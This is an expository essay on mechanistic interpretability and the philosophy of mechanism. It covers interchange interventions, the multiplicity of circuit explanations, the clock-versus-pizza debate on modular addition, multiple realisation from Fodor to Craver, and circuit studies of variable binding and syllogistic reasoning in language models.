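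The hand-built network illustrates such a prediction. The swaps used only zeros and ones, but if the network compares the objects in each pair, it should also handle other numbers. Given (5, 2, 2, 9), it correctly answers "yes", because both pairs differ. A table with sixteen entries would have no answer for this input. For (0, 1, 0, 300), however, the differences are 1 and 300, and y = 299 − 297.99 = 1.01, so the network wrongly answers "no". In general, it fails when both pairs differ and one difference is more than 199 times the other. The simple model predicts the successes, but predicting this failure requires looking at the weights.

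A match can also depend on testing too narrow a range of inputs. If researchers tested the network only on inputs whose first pair matches, they could conclude that it checks the second pair and ignores the first. That model would fit all their data but fail on inputs whose first pair differs. *A small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar example of two models that agree when two inputs are always equal but disagree once the inputs can vary independently.

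The best evidence that internal matches can predict new behaviour comes from Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They tried to predict whether a language model would answer correctly on inputs unlike those used to find the mechanism. Their five tasks included completing sentences about who gave something to whom, recalling facts, and judging whether a price lies between two others. In the price task, one change was to replace the dollar sign with a lira sign, which doesn't affect the comparison. Changes of this kind still made the models less accurate.

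One of their methods, counterfactual simulation, uses swaps to predict whether an answer is correct. Suppose the model has answered a question about prices in lira. The researchers take the state that normally carries the result of the comparison and put it into the model's runs on several dollar questions that it answered correctly. They check how much probability the altered runs give to the model's answer to the lira question. A high probability suggests that the answer came through the usual mechanism, so they predict that it is correct. If the probability is low, the model may have reached its answer in some other way, and they predict a mistake. Their other method, value probing, measures how clearly the state falls on one side of the boundary between a variable's possible values.

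They compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with probes trained on activations that had no known role in the task. They measured performance by AUC-ROC, the chance that a method gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On familiar inputs, the causal methods did about as well as confidence or slightly better. On changed inputs, they did significantly better than the existing methods, and counterfactual simulation improved the average AUC-ROC by 13.84 per cent.

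Huang and colleagues looked for mechanisms with linear translations, so their results do not show how well more flexible ones would predict. Sutter and colleagues provide some evidence on this. They trained a flexible translation on sentences with one set of names, and its accuracy was low on sentences with another set because it had learned something about particular names that did not carry over. Together, the two studies support Geiger and colleagues' proposal that prediction can separate informative matches from contrived ones, though neither compared both kinds of translation on the same prediction task.

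A successful prediction is still imperfect evidence for a proposed process. A model may answer a new question correctly using a different process, especially if several circuits can produce the same behaviour. A mechanism may also change with further training, and Geiger and colleagues point out that predicting these changes requires some knowledge of how the system learns.

### Removing transistors from a microprocessor

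Even complete access to a system does not help much without a good hypothesis about what its parts do. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles. Engineers already know how the processor works, so Jonas and Kording could check the methods' results against that knowledge. They used a simulation that reproduced all 3,510 transistors and could run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

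In one experiment, researchers removed each transistor from a processor in turn and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped some games but not others, and some of these transistors were needed for only one game. A neuroscientist who interpreted these results as if they came from a brain might conclude that the processor had Donkey Kong transistors and Space Invaders transistors.

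Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". The transistors carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, and each game needs only the operations its program uses. A transistor might be essential to Donkey Kong and irrelevant to Space Invaders only because the two programs use the processor differently. Testing a fourth game could change how the transistor is classified, even though the transistor itself would be the same.

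The removals did establish causal facts, since some games could not start without certain transistors. The mistake is to describe what a part does by naming the whole system's task. Jonas and Kording suggest that the results would have been more meaningful if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation, so that each removal affected one known function. An engineer who suspects that a group of transistors adds two numbers could also test this by replacing one of the numbers with its value from another moment. Whichever game is running, the sum should change by exactly the difference between the old and new values, unless it is too large for the register.

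## Telling one mechanism from several, and when the difference matters

The three multiplying devices contain different mechanisms because engineers designed them differently. Nobody designs the mechanisms inside a trained neural network, so a researcher who finds one has to ask whether a second search would have found another. Two networks that share an ability may also use different mechanisms, as may a single network when it handles two kinds of input.

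### Counting the explanations of one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the explanations that fit a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output, and they trained it to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one input is 1 and 0 otherwise. This function can be built from simpler logical steps in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is, and output 1 if either is true.

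The researchers first listed the possible circuits, meaning the parts of the network that connect the inputs to the output, and ran each one with everything else deleted. Of these, 85 computed the function perfectly. The researchers then tried to label every unit in each of those circuits with a logical operation that fitted its activations. On average, a circuit had 535.8 consistent sets of labels, for a total of 45,543 labelled circuits.

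The same unit can fit more than one functional label. Suppose a unit's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If anything above 0.25 counts as "on", the unit computes "or". If only values above 0.75 count, it computes "and". Each label may then allow different labels for the units that come after it.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and using interchange interventions to look for units that matched its steps. They tried only two algorithms on this network and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of labelled circuits rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. None of the networks had exactly one labelled circuit. Training a network on up to four logical functions at once reduced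 the counts, but not to one.

These figures count descriptions that pass the usual tests, and two descriptions may differ only in where they put a threshold or which redundant unit they include. They don't mean that tens of thousands of mechanisms were running inside a network with six hidden units. The function also has only four possible inputs, so a wrong description has few chances to fail. Still, the result adds something to the triviality theorem of Sutter and colleagues, which relied on very flexible translations, because here many incompatible explanations passed even with simple translations.

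Méloux and colleagues leave open whether it matters that more than one explanation can fit the same network. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may likewise be content with any explanation that lets them do so. The problem arises when a researcher finds one circuit and calls it *the* mechanism, or finds two and concludes that there are two mechanisms.

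### The clock and the pizza

The best-known dispute about whether networks share a mechanism concerns addition modulo 59. This means subtracting 59 from any sum of 59 or more, so 40 + 30 gives 11. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on this task and argued that some learned a different algorithm from others.

Both proposed algorithms begin by placing the numbers from 0 to 58 on a circle. The number *a* goes to the point

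(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/59

The whole number *k* is the circle's frequency. Adding 1 moves a number *k* places round the circle, so consecutive numbers are next to each other if *k* = 1 and 17 places apart if *k* = 17. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies.

The clock algorithm adds the two angles, much as we add three hours to ten o'clock and get one o'clock. To do so, it multiplies coordinates of the two points:

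cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

It then scores every possible answer *c* by how close it is to the resulting angle:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

The correct answer always scores 1, the highest possible value.

The pizza algorithm finds the point halfway between *a* and *b*, which standard trigonometric identities give as

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

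The second factor depends only on the sum, so the midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre. The space around each line forms a pair of opposite slices, and the algorithm works out which slices the midpoint is in. Its scores are

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. When two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet, and every answer scores close to 0. One network that Zhong and colleagues studied had circles with frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For 40 + 30, the extra factor is 0.03 on the frequency-3 circle, which therefore barely helps distinguish the right answer from the others, but 0.93 on the frequency-17 circle. Combining circles makes up for this. The network was right on 32.8 per cent of sums when the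 researchers kept only its main circle, and on 91.4 per cent when they kept three.

The clock algorithm has to multiply values from the two inputs, which a transformer's attention can do, while the pizza algorithm needs only sums and absolute values, which simple units can easily produce. Zhong and colleagues therefore compared a network that had ordinary, learned attention to one whose attention was fixed. In the fixed-attention network, the score of the correct answer depended heavily on a − b, as the pizza formula predicts. When they isolated this network's circles one at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the clock formula for about 75 per cent.

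Zhong and colleagues also measured how the scores responded to small changes in the representation of each input. In the pizza algorithm the two inputs have the same effect, while in the clock algorithm they generally do not. On a scale where 100 per cent means identical responses, the fixed-attention network reached 99.37 per cent and the learned-attention network 33.36 per cent. They concluded that the first used the pizza algorithm and the second the clock algorithm. Small changes to a network's design could switch it from one algorithm to the other, and some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel.

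### One algorithm or two

Two re-analyses in 2025 questioned this conclusion. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, described a more abstract algorithm that covers both cases. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. Since 59 is prime, it can't be split into smaller factors like this, so the networks approximate the method. Each unit responds to a range of numbers that are neighbours on one of the circles, and only the correct answer fits the responses on all the circles. The number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus.

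McCracken and colleagues did not deny that clocks and pizzas could be different circuits. They compared the situation to breadth-first search, a standard way to explore a network of connections. Programmers can implement this search with different data structures. On this view, Zhong and colleagues had found two implementations of one algorithm.

In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined two of the original trained networks, one of each supposed type. In the first layer after the attention step, they took the units that shared a frequency and compared their input values across all 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of numbers. In the learned-attention network, these values formed a filled disc, the shape that comes from adding points on a circle. If the network had already added the angles, the values should have formed a ring, because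 every sum of angles is a point on the circle. The fixed-attention network produced an almost identical disc. In both networks, the units were also most active when *a* and *b* were close together, a pattern previously associated only with the pizza algorithm.

The researchers concluded that the clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in such networks. They supported this with hundreds of newly trained networks, in which fixed and learned attention gave very similar results. A network of another design, which received the two points side by side rather than added together, did form a different shape. Its first layer formed a torus, the surface of a doughnut. Adding matching coordinates turns this torus into the disc, which no longer shows which number came first, but the order doesn't affect the sum.

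The shared disc is strong evidence against two separate algorithms, but the networks still differ in how they respond, as Zhong and colleagues measured.

| Level of detail | Fixed attention compared with learned attention |
|---|---|
| Result | Same: both add modulo 59 |
| Abstract algorithm | Same: several circles together single out one answer |
| Shape formed in the first layer | Same: a disc for each frequency |
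| Response to small changes in the two inputs | Different: nearly symmetrical with fixed attention, much less so with learned attention |
| Errors when only one circle remains | Different: with fixed attention, accuracy drops to zero at certain distances between *a* and *b*, while with learned attention it does not depend on the distance |

It is reasonable to say that these networks add in the same way if the question is just how they add, but anyone who needs to know which sums will go wrong after damage has to treat them separately.

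Similarity between mechanisms can also be a matter of degree. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) developed a test of whether two networks share a mechanism. The test doesn't require a description of that mechanism. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect the task. If the two networks share a mechanism, a variant of one should resemble the other about as often as it resembles its own original. The test gives a score from 0 to 1.

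To check the test, they built transformers that decide whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four designs sorted the list and two used counting. Different sorting designs scored 0.43 on average against one another, but only 0.01 against the counting designs. The test separated all six designs and also showed that the four sorting methods had something in common. On the task of working out who received an object, models resembled others in their own family, with average scores of 0.73 among GPT-2 models and 0.92 among Pythia models. The average between the families was 0.13.

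### Circuits that look different but work alike

The circuits identified in a language model can differ even when the underlying mechanism is the same. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (June 2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues tested whether Pythia models use different mechanisms to copy rare and common words. Each prompt contained five random words, a sixth word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the sixth word. The task is the same whatever the words are, so the researchers could vary only how common they were, using four frequency bands and a mixed set.

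They found the circuits with an automatic method that removes each connection between a model's components if cutting it hardly changes the output. They ran it three times on each of the five sets of words in each of five models, which had between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. This gave 75 circuits.

Most of the difference in connections between the circuits came from the search method, not from word frequency. In the largest model, two circuits from different frequency bands had only about 37 per cent of their combined connections in common, but two from the same band had only about 39 per cent. If either of two connections can do a job, the method can cut one but must then keep the other, and small chance differences in the sample decide which. The circuits for the rarest words were also larger than those for the most common ones, which at first suggested specialisation.

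To test whether the remaining difference mattered, the researchers added the connections found for only one set of words to the core that all five sets shared. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the set the connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others, so connections that seemed specific to rare words were nearly as useful for common ones. In the four larger models, adding the connections shared by at least three of the five sets closed at least 99 per cent of the gap between the core and the full circuits. Interchange interventions supported this finding. When the researchers moved an internal state from a prompt in one set to a prompt in another, these four models gave the source prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, and swaps within a set did no better.

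Word frequency did have some effects. All the models settled on their answers in later layers when the words were rare. In the largest model, circuits from the rarer bands were 92.1 per cent accurate on common words, but circuits from the more common bands were only 71.7 per cent accurate on rare ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this difference to size, since the rarer bands' circuits are larger and contain most of the connections in the others. Consistent with that, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models on a second task, subject-verb agreement, where rare words did not consistently produce larger circuits.

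Failing to find two mechanisms is informative only if the method would have detected them. The researchers therefore built a task that had two. The first token of each prompt specified which rule a small transformer had to follow. Under one rule, it had to find an earlier occurrence of a given token and copy the token after it. Under the other, it had to ignore the prompt and recall a pairing it had learned in training. They trained ten such transformers, and seven learned both rules. In six of the seven, removing the attention heads from the later layers damaged copying but spared recall, while removing the other units from those layers did the reverse.

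In these six transformers, circuits from repeated searches under one rule were interchangeable. Connections specific to one rule's circuit did not help on the other rule. When complete circuits were tested on the other rule, they favoured its answer over that of their own rule about 58 per cent of the time, not far above chance. The method can therefore detect two mechanisms when they are as separate as these. It might miss a subtler division in an ordinary language model, such as one between token positions, which these circuits do not distinguish.

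### Trying each circuit on the other's cases

The Pythia study suggests a general test for when a researcher has found one circuit on cases of type A and another on cases of type B. The researcher runs each circuit alone on both types, then compares any loss of accuracy with the loss seen among circuits found by repeating the search on a single type. Without that comparison, ordinary variation in the search could be mistaken for a second mechanism.

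For the connections that seem special to one type, Bayat Makou and colleagues express the result as a ratio:

transfer = average gain on the other types ÷ gain on the original type

In the largest Pythia model, this ratio is 73.3 ÷ 75.6, or about 0.97. A value near 1 means that the connections help all types about equally, while a value near 0 means that they help only their own type. In the task with two rules, the average was −0.06.

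If both circuits work on both types of case, there is no reason to count two mechanisms at that level of detail. If neither works on the other's cases, there are probably two. One-way transfer is harder to interpret. A fourth multiplying device might look up products when both digits are 5 or less and use repeated addition for the rest. Its table alone can find 3 × 4 but not 7 × 8, while its adder and counter alone can find both if someone reroutes the small digits to them. Two quite different mechanisms would show the same one-way pattern as the larger and smaller circuits in Pythia. An engineer could tell the cases apart by checking whether the circuit that works on both types of case contains the other one. In Pythia, the larger circuit contains most of the smaller one, whereas the device's adder and counter do not contain its table.

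The test also fails if the researcher includes too much in each circuit, because a circuit that contains both mechanisms will work in every case. Many earlier studies kept all the outgoing connections of any component in the circuit, including those that the search had rejected. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this with the shared core in the largest Pythia model, the core's measured accuracy rose by 85 percentage points. They recommend keeping only the connections that the search selected.

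### Fodor on money and Kim on jade

Even if the test finds two mechanisms, one word for both may still be the best choice. When different mechanisms carry out the same function, philosophers call it multiple realisation, and they have argued for decades about what it means for psychology. In a 1967 paper, Hilary Putnam pointed out that if pain were a single type of brain state, mammals, reptiles and octopuses would all have to be capable of that state, which he thought very unlikely.

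Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, used multiple realisation to defend sciences such as psychology and economics against the idea that their laws must eventually reduce to those of physics. Suppose a special science has a law that S₁ situations bring about S₂ situations. To reduce this law to physics in the sense Fodor had in mind, we need three others:

- S₁ situations are exactly those with a physical property P₁.
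- S₂ situations are exactly those with a physical property P₂.
- P₁ situations bring about P₂ situations.

Fodor doubted that suitable physical properties exist. His example was Gresham's law, usually stated as "bad money drives out good". The law is about monetary exchanges, which people can make by handing over strings of wampum (shell beads) or dollar bills, or by signing a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but a physical description that covered them all would be a long list of unlike things joined by "or". Economists' interest in these events doesn't depend on any physical property they share. Fodor thought psychology was probably related to neurology in the same way, because a nervous system may achieve one psychological result by many different means, and a computer might achieve it without neurons.

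Jaegwon Kim accepted multiple realisation for the sake of argument but drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992). He compared pain to jade. "Jade" names two minerals with different chemical structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose geologists test many pieces of jade, find that all of them are green, and then discover that every piece was jadeite. They have good evidence that jadeite is green but none that nephrite is, even though the shared name made their results seem to apply to both.

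Kim argued that the same applies to a psychological kind with very different realisations. If a particular pain gets its causal powers from the physical state that realises it, a finding about human pain gives little reason to expect the same in Martians with a different physical make-up. He concluded that such kinds are "disqualified as proper scientific kinds", a phrase McClamrock quotes and disputes in *Emergence Unscathed*. On Kim's view, science should study human pain and Martian pain separately. Millikan (1999) similarly holds in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"* that if psychological words name functional properties with many realisations, then human, ape, Martian and robot psychology must be different sciences.

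Kim noted that mechanisms for the same function might differ within a single system, not just between species. Language models seem to have several mechanisms for ordinary addition. Taken strictly, Kim's argument would then divide the psychology of a single system.

Kim is right that a finding about one thing may not hold for another with the same name, but the jade example is a better reason to be cautious about particular generalisations than to give up the word. Jadeite and nephrite are both tough stones that take a good polish, so a carver who learns that one can survive as a thin blade will be roughly right to expect the same of the other, but a chemist who infers the composition of one from the other will be wrong. Similarly, Gresham's law can apply to both coins and paper money because it depends on what people will accept in payment, but we have to distinguish the two to predict what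 happens to money in a fire.

Knowing why mechanisms agree also helps predict where they might differ. The multiplying devices give the same products because their makers rejected any design that did not. Nobody required them to take the same time or break down in the same way, so it would be a coincidence if they did. Similarly, training rewards networks for their outputs, so two networks trained on the same task should agree on the outputs that training rewarded. We have less reason to expect them to agree on unusual inputs or after damage.

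### Craver on splitting kinds

Craver argues in *Mechanisms and natural kinds* that we cannot settle such questions only by splitting a category whenever we find two mechanisms under it. This rule fits a popular account of natural kinds, on which the members of a kind share a cluster of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. But human convention plays a part in deciding which mechanisms define a kind and when two mechanisms count as the same type, and Craver thinks this part cannot be eliminated.

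The rule is to split a capacity if two mechanisms produce it, but whether there are two depends on the level of detail. No two of the networks trained to add modulo 59 are alike when described in enough detail, but all that add correctly are the same under a coarse enough description. Researchers have to choose a level, and the sensible choice depends on what they want to explain.

Splitting mechanisms according to one's purpose is not arbitrary, because once someone has said what they want to explain or predict, a given difference between mechanisms either affects it or doesn't. Two researchers with different purposes can therefore draw the line in different places without either being wrong.

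### H.M. and the splitting of memory

Human memory is a famous example of a category that researchers had to split. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of the medial temporal lobes on both sides of Henry Molaison's brain, including much of the hippocampus, to treat his severe epilepsy. Molaison, whom scientists called H.M. until his death, had fewer seizures afterward, but he could no longer form lasting memories of facts and events. He could still hold a conversation and repeat a short string of digits, but he soon forgot people he had just met.

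The psychologist Brenda Milner tested whether H.M. could learn a skill. He had to draw a line between two outlines of a star, one inside the other, while he could see the star and his hand only in a mirror. This is difficult at first because the mirror reverses some movements. He made ten attempts a day for three days, and Milner counted an error each time his pencil crossed an outline. His errors fell sharply on the first day. He kept most of this improvement on the second and third days, and by the end he made very few errors. Yet he did not remember having done the task before.

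Milner measured the effect of the same practice in two ways, by H.M.'s improvement and by his recollection of the sessions. If a single memory system had stored everything about the sessions, the damage that wiped out his recollection should also have wiped out his improvement. In another experiment, however, H.M. made more than 200 attempts at a maze that required him to remember a sequence of turns, and got no better.

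H.M.'s results alone could also be explained by a single weakened memory system, if drawing demands less of it than recollection does. The reverse pattern in other patients counts against this. In 1996, Barbara Knowlton and colleagues asked people to predict the weather from cards only loosely connected with it. People with Parkinson's disease, which affects a different part of the brain, learned little but could remember the session, while people with amnesia learned at a normal rate at first but remembered the session poorly. A single system that varies only in strength cannot easily produce both patterns. The same reasoning applies to the small transformers with two rules, where one kind of damage impaired copying and another impaired recall.

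Psychologists now distinguish declarative memory from several non-declarative kinds, including memory for skills. Declarative memory stores facts and events that a person can consciously recall. The medial temporal lobes are essential for forming new declarative memories, while skills depend largely on other structures. People still use the word "memory" for all of these, which causes no trouble in most conversations. For example, a healthy person who has practised mirror drawing for three days will usually have improved and also remember practising.

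### When one word is enough

Fodor's, Kim's and Craver's points are compatible if we judge a functional word by the purpose it is used for. One word is adequate for a purpose when the predictions needed for that purpose are the same for every mechanism the word covers, even if the mechanisms differ in other ways. How closely the predictions must match also depends on the purpose, since a difference of a tenth of a second may matter to a psychologist but not to a shopper.

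The criterion gives different verdicts on the same word when the purpose changes.

| Functional description | Purpose | Do the mechanisms agree? |
|---|---|---|
| The device multiplies | Working out a bill | Yes, all three devices return the same products |
| The device multiplies | Predicting how long 7 × 7 will take | No |
| The network adds modulo 59 | Getting the sum | Yes |
| The network adds modulo 59 | Predicting its errors when one circle is left | No, because only some networks are sensitive to the distance between the numbers |
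| The transformer supplies the token that goes with this one | Predicting what happens if someone edits the prompt | No, because copying follows the edit and recall does not |
| The stone is jade | Deciding whether it is tough enough to carve | Yes, closely enough |
| The stone is jade | Predicting its chemical composition | No |
| The patient remembers the practice | Predicting whether practice will improve a skill | No, if the patient has H.M.'s kind of brain damage |

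Copying in the Pythia models doesn't need its own row. Nobody has found a second mechanism for it, so we can say the model "copies" both rare and common words without comparing mechanisms.

Users can apply the criterion without knowing the mechanisms if they can test every relevant case, as with products of single digits. If their purpose extends to untested conditions, they need to know which mechanisms might be at work and whether those mechanisms would produce different results there. Past agreement is weak evidence that the results will still match if the new conditions affect one mechanism and not another. For example, skill and recollection went together in nearly everyone psychologists had tested, but they could not infer from this what would happen to someone without a working hippocampus.

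People can always invent a purpose for which two mechanisms differ, but one word can still cover both, because no word has to serve every purpose. A person who says "she remembers how to swim" does not need a theory of memory systems. But a therapist teaching a patient with amnesia to use a walking frame has to distinguish between memory systems, because the patient may learn to use the frame well and still need a note on the door as a reminder to take it.

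## Checking a claim that a language model reasons

Someone who remembers that it rained last night and knows that rain makes the streets wet will conclude that the streets are wet. A language model given the same two premises will usually write the same conclusion. Anyone can see from the output that the conclusion follows, but many definitions of reasoning also require the reasoner to reach it in a certain way. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about what that requirement should be.

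### What "reasons" may claim

The philosopher Paul Boghossian proposed a demanding condition on inference, the Taking Condition. As Smithies quotes it in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, a thinker who infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. A person might believe both premises about the rain but rely only on a neighbour's word for the belief that the streets are wet. That person has not inferred the belief from the premises.

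The condition seems too strict for quick, everyday inferences. Boghossian himself notes that in the rain example the conclusion seems to come automatically, without a separate state of taking the premises to support it. Smithies argues that the condition cannot plausibly explain all the knowledge people think they gain by inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017) propose a weaker version in *Inferential Transitions*. On their view, a system implicitly takes its premises to support a conclusion if a rule built into its architecture leads from one to the other. The representations must have parts arranged somewhat like the words in a sentence, and, as Millière and Buckner explain, the rule must be a logical one that leads from truths to truths.

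To test the demanding version in a language model, researchers would look for an internal state that tracks whether the premises support the conclusion. They would then replace that state with the one the model produces for an argument whose premises don't support its conclusion, and check whether the model still drew the original conclusion. Even a successful experiment might not satisfy everyone because, as Millière and Buckner point out, if reasoning is a change in beliefs, a system without beliefs cannot reason.

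In *Moving beyond content-specific computation in artificial neural networks*, Shea draws a distinction that is easier to test. A content-specific computation depends on what its inputs are about. For example, a model may have learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the", which does not help it with any other sentence. A non-content-specific computation applies the same procedure to any content. For example, the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q" works equally well for rain and interest rates. Shea thinks that human thought combines both kinds of computation, which have complementary strengths and weaknesses. A checker can look for non-content-specific computation by changing the content of a problem and seeing whether the same parts of the network process the new content in the same steps.

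Lawrence and Maasch (2025), in *Beyond Reasoning Zombies*, define reasoning as a process of applying rules exactly. At each step, the reasoner has a set of rules R, beliefs B and evidence E, and it forms its next belief by applying one of the rules:

Bₜ₊₁ = r(Bₜ, Eₜ₊₁), where r is a rule in Rₜ

A step is valid if it results from applying a rule in this way, and sound if the premises are also true. Validity does not depend on how the reasoner chooses its rules. Someone who applies correct rules of algebra at random and never solves the equation reasons validly under this definition, while someone who copies the solution from a neighbour does not. The rules can be learned, so the definition does not exclude neural networks.

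Lawrence and Maasch call a system a "reasoning zombie" if it behaves like a reasoner but lacks a valid internal process. A perfect zombie would match a reasoner in every situation. They consider this purely theoretical, but argue that imperfect zombies already exist. They don't try to settle whether current language models are reasoning zombies.

Lawrence and Maasch's definition needs a further restriction before anyone can use it to identify zombies. Block's lookup-table machine follows a rule exactly when it finds the strings that match the conversation so far and types the next sentence. Lawrence and Maasch accept that a great many things satisfy their definition, and give next-token prediction as an example. They leave researchers to specify the rules, beliefs and evidence in each case. The claim that "the model applies rules" therefore rules out almost nothing. A process claim that could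 be false is "the model gets from 'all A are B' and 'all B are C' to 'all A are C' by linking the premises through B."

### The case for simulated reasoning

In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) defend a more permissive view of reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. These models imitate people thinking aloud by trying out a line of thought, finding mistakes in it and building on what they have written. Kempt and Lavie argue that this is a form of reasoning because it solves problems and produces new information, even though the models lack human common sense and experience of the world and may therefore fail in surprising ways.

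Some critics reply that prediction from data differs from causal reasoning, in which people use a theory to work out what must or cannot happen. Kempt and Lavie accept that the models reason differently from people, but deny that this makes the models' reasoning worse. They would rather ask whether the reasoning reaches a human level than whether it is human-like.

Whether a simulation is the real thing depends on what it simulates. A simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet, but a person who simulates adding two numbers has added them. Kempt and Lavie's view is plausible if reasoning is like addition in this respect. But their argument also relies on a claim about process, that these models differ from parrots partly because they can gain information from their own output. If a model's answer did not depend on the steps it wrote, this part of the argument would fail for that answer.

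| Account | What it requires besides a correct conclusion | What would count against it in a particular case |
|---|---|---|
| Boghossian | The model takes the premises to support the conclusion, and concludes for that reason | Changing the state that registers support has no effect on the conclusion |
| Shea's non-content-specific computation | The same procedure works whatever the problem is about | The model uses separate associations for different contents |
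| Lawrence and Maasch | Each step applies a stated rule exactly | The internal states follow the rule only roughly or only on some inputs |
| Kempt and Lavie | The model works through the problem and builds on its own steps | Changing the steps has no effect on the answer |

### Following a chain of assignments

The clearest evidence that a transformer can learn a procedure that works for any content comes from a small model. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, trained a transformer with 37.8 million weights to read short computer programs. A shortened example is:

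b = 8, k = 3, q = b, z = q, #z:

The last item is a query for the value of z. To answer it, the model has to go from z to q, from q to b, and from b to 8, and ignore k. The real programs had 17 lines, used any of 26 letters and ten digits, and required between one and four such steps. They also contained distracting chains, some of which branched off the right one. Wu and colleagues generated 500,000 programs, kept 49,000 for testing, and found that the trained model was more than 99.9 per cent accurate on those.

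The model improved in stages. For the first 800 training steps, it learned only that the answer is a digit, and about 12 per cent of its answers were right. Accuracy then jumped to 56 per cent because the model had learned to give the number on the first line, or sometimes the second. This shortcut often worked because long chains tended to start near the top of the program. Much later, accuracy rose to 99 per cent for chains of every length.

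To find out how the final model worked, the researchers used interchange interventions. For each program, they made a second version with a different starting number, such as b = 5 instead of b = 8. They copied the activations for one token at one layer from the second version into the first, and checked whether the model answered 5. When the answer was not near the top of the program, the position where copying changed the model's output moved along the chain, from one assignment to the next between about the sixth and ninth layers, and then to the query. One attention head helped with both the second and the third step, which suggests that the model did not have entirely separate machinery for each.

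Wu and colleagues also looked for directions in the activations that carried only the digit or only the variable's name. Swapping the digit directions had the predicted effect in 92.17 per cent of cases, and swapping the name directions did in 87.08 per cent. The network thus seems to store names and values separately and combine them when needed, as a procedure for arbitrary names and values requires. The tracing was less complete for four-step programs, the longest chains, where the signal disappeared after the second assignment although the model still answered correctly.

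The model never stopped using its first-line shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, the number usually went straight to the end of the program in the early layers, and swaps at that point succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time throughout training. The model used the general procedure when the shortcut would have given the wrong answer. "The model follows the chain" therefore describes well how it handles some programs but not others, and its nearly perfect test score does not distinguish the two kinds of program.

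### A syllogism circuit and world knowledge

That transformer saw nothing but programs. A model that has learned from ordinary text also has information about what is likely to be true, which could help or interfere when it has to work out what follows from a premise. Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024), in *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, studied this in GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 345 million weights. They gave it syllogisms such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are" and compared the scores it assigned to C, the right continuation, and B, the term that links the premises:

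margin = score(C) − score(B)

A positive margin means that the model prefers the right answer. The researchers changed the second B to a new letter, which breaks the link between the premises. They used interventions to find the parts of the network that responded to the difference.

In the circuit they found, some early attention heads favour B, because B appeared in "All A are B" and the model tends to repeat it. Other heads detect that B occurs twice. A head in the eleventh layer then lowers the score of B, and later heads carry information about C to the end of the sentence. Kim and colleagues describe this as correcting an error, which differs from applying a textbook rule of inference.

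They tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of attention heads with average values. Performance dropped when they replaced the outputs of the circuit's heads. When they replaced those of all the other heads instead, the circuit alone restored the original performance. The results also held when they used numbers in place of letters or changed "all" to "each". The circuit was therefore both necessary and sufficient for these abstract arguments.

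The researchers then replaced the letters with words. Some premises were true ("All men are humans. All humans are mortal."), and others were false ("All pilots are people. All people are blond."). The circuit was necessary for both, but it was sufficient only when the premises were true. Kim and colleagues concluded that heads that encode world knowledge contaminate the circuit. Millière and Buckner say that conflicting knowledge can override the circuit.

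The experiment with false premises gives only indirect support for this interpretation. If the other heads only interfered, removing their influence should have improved performance, but the circuit alone did worse than the complete model. Some heads outside the circuit must therefore help with false premises, unless the averaging itself lowered performance. Another experiment gives more direct evidence that content matters. The subject of the argument, A or "pilots", should make no difference to whether C is a better continuation than B. Changing it left the average margin the same when the terms were letters, but lowered it by 0.66 when they were words. The effect varied a lot between examples (standard deviation 1.27).

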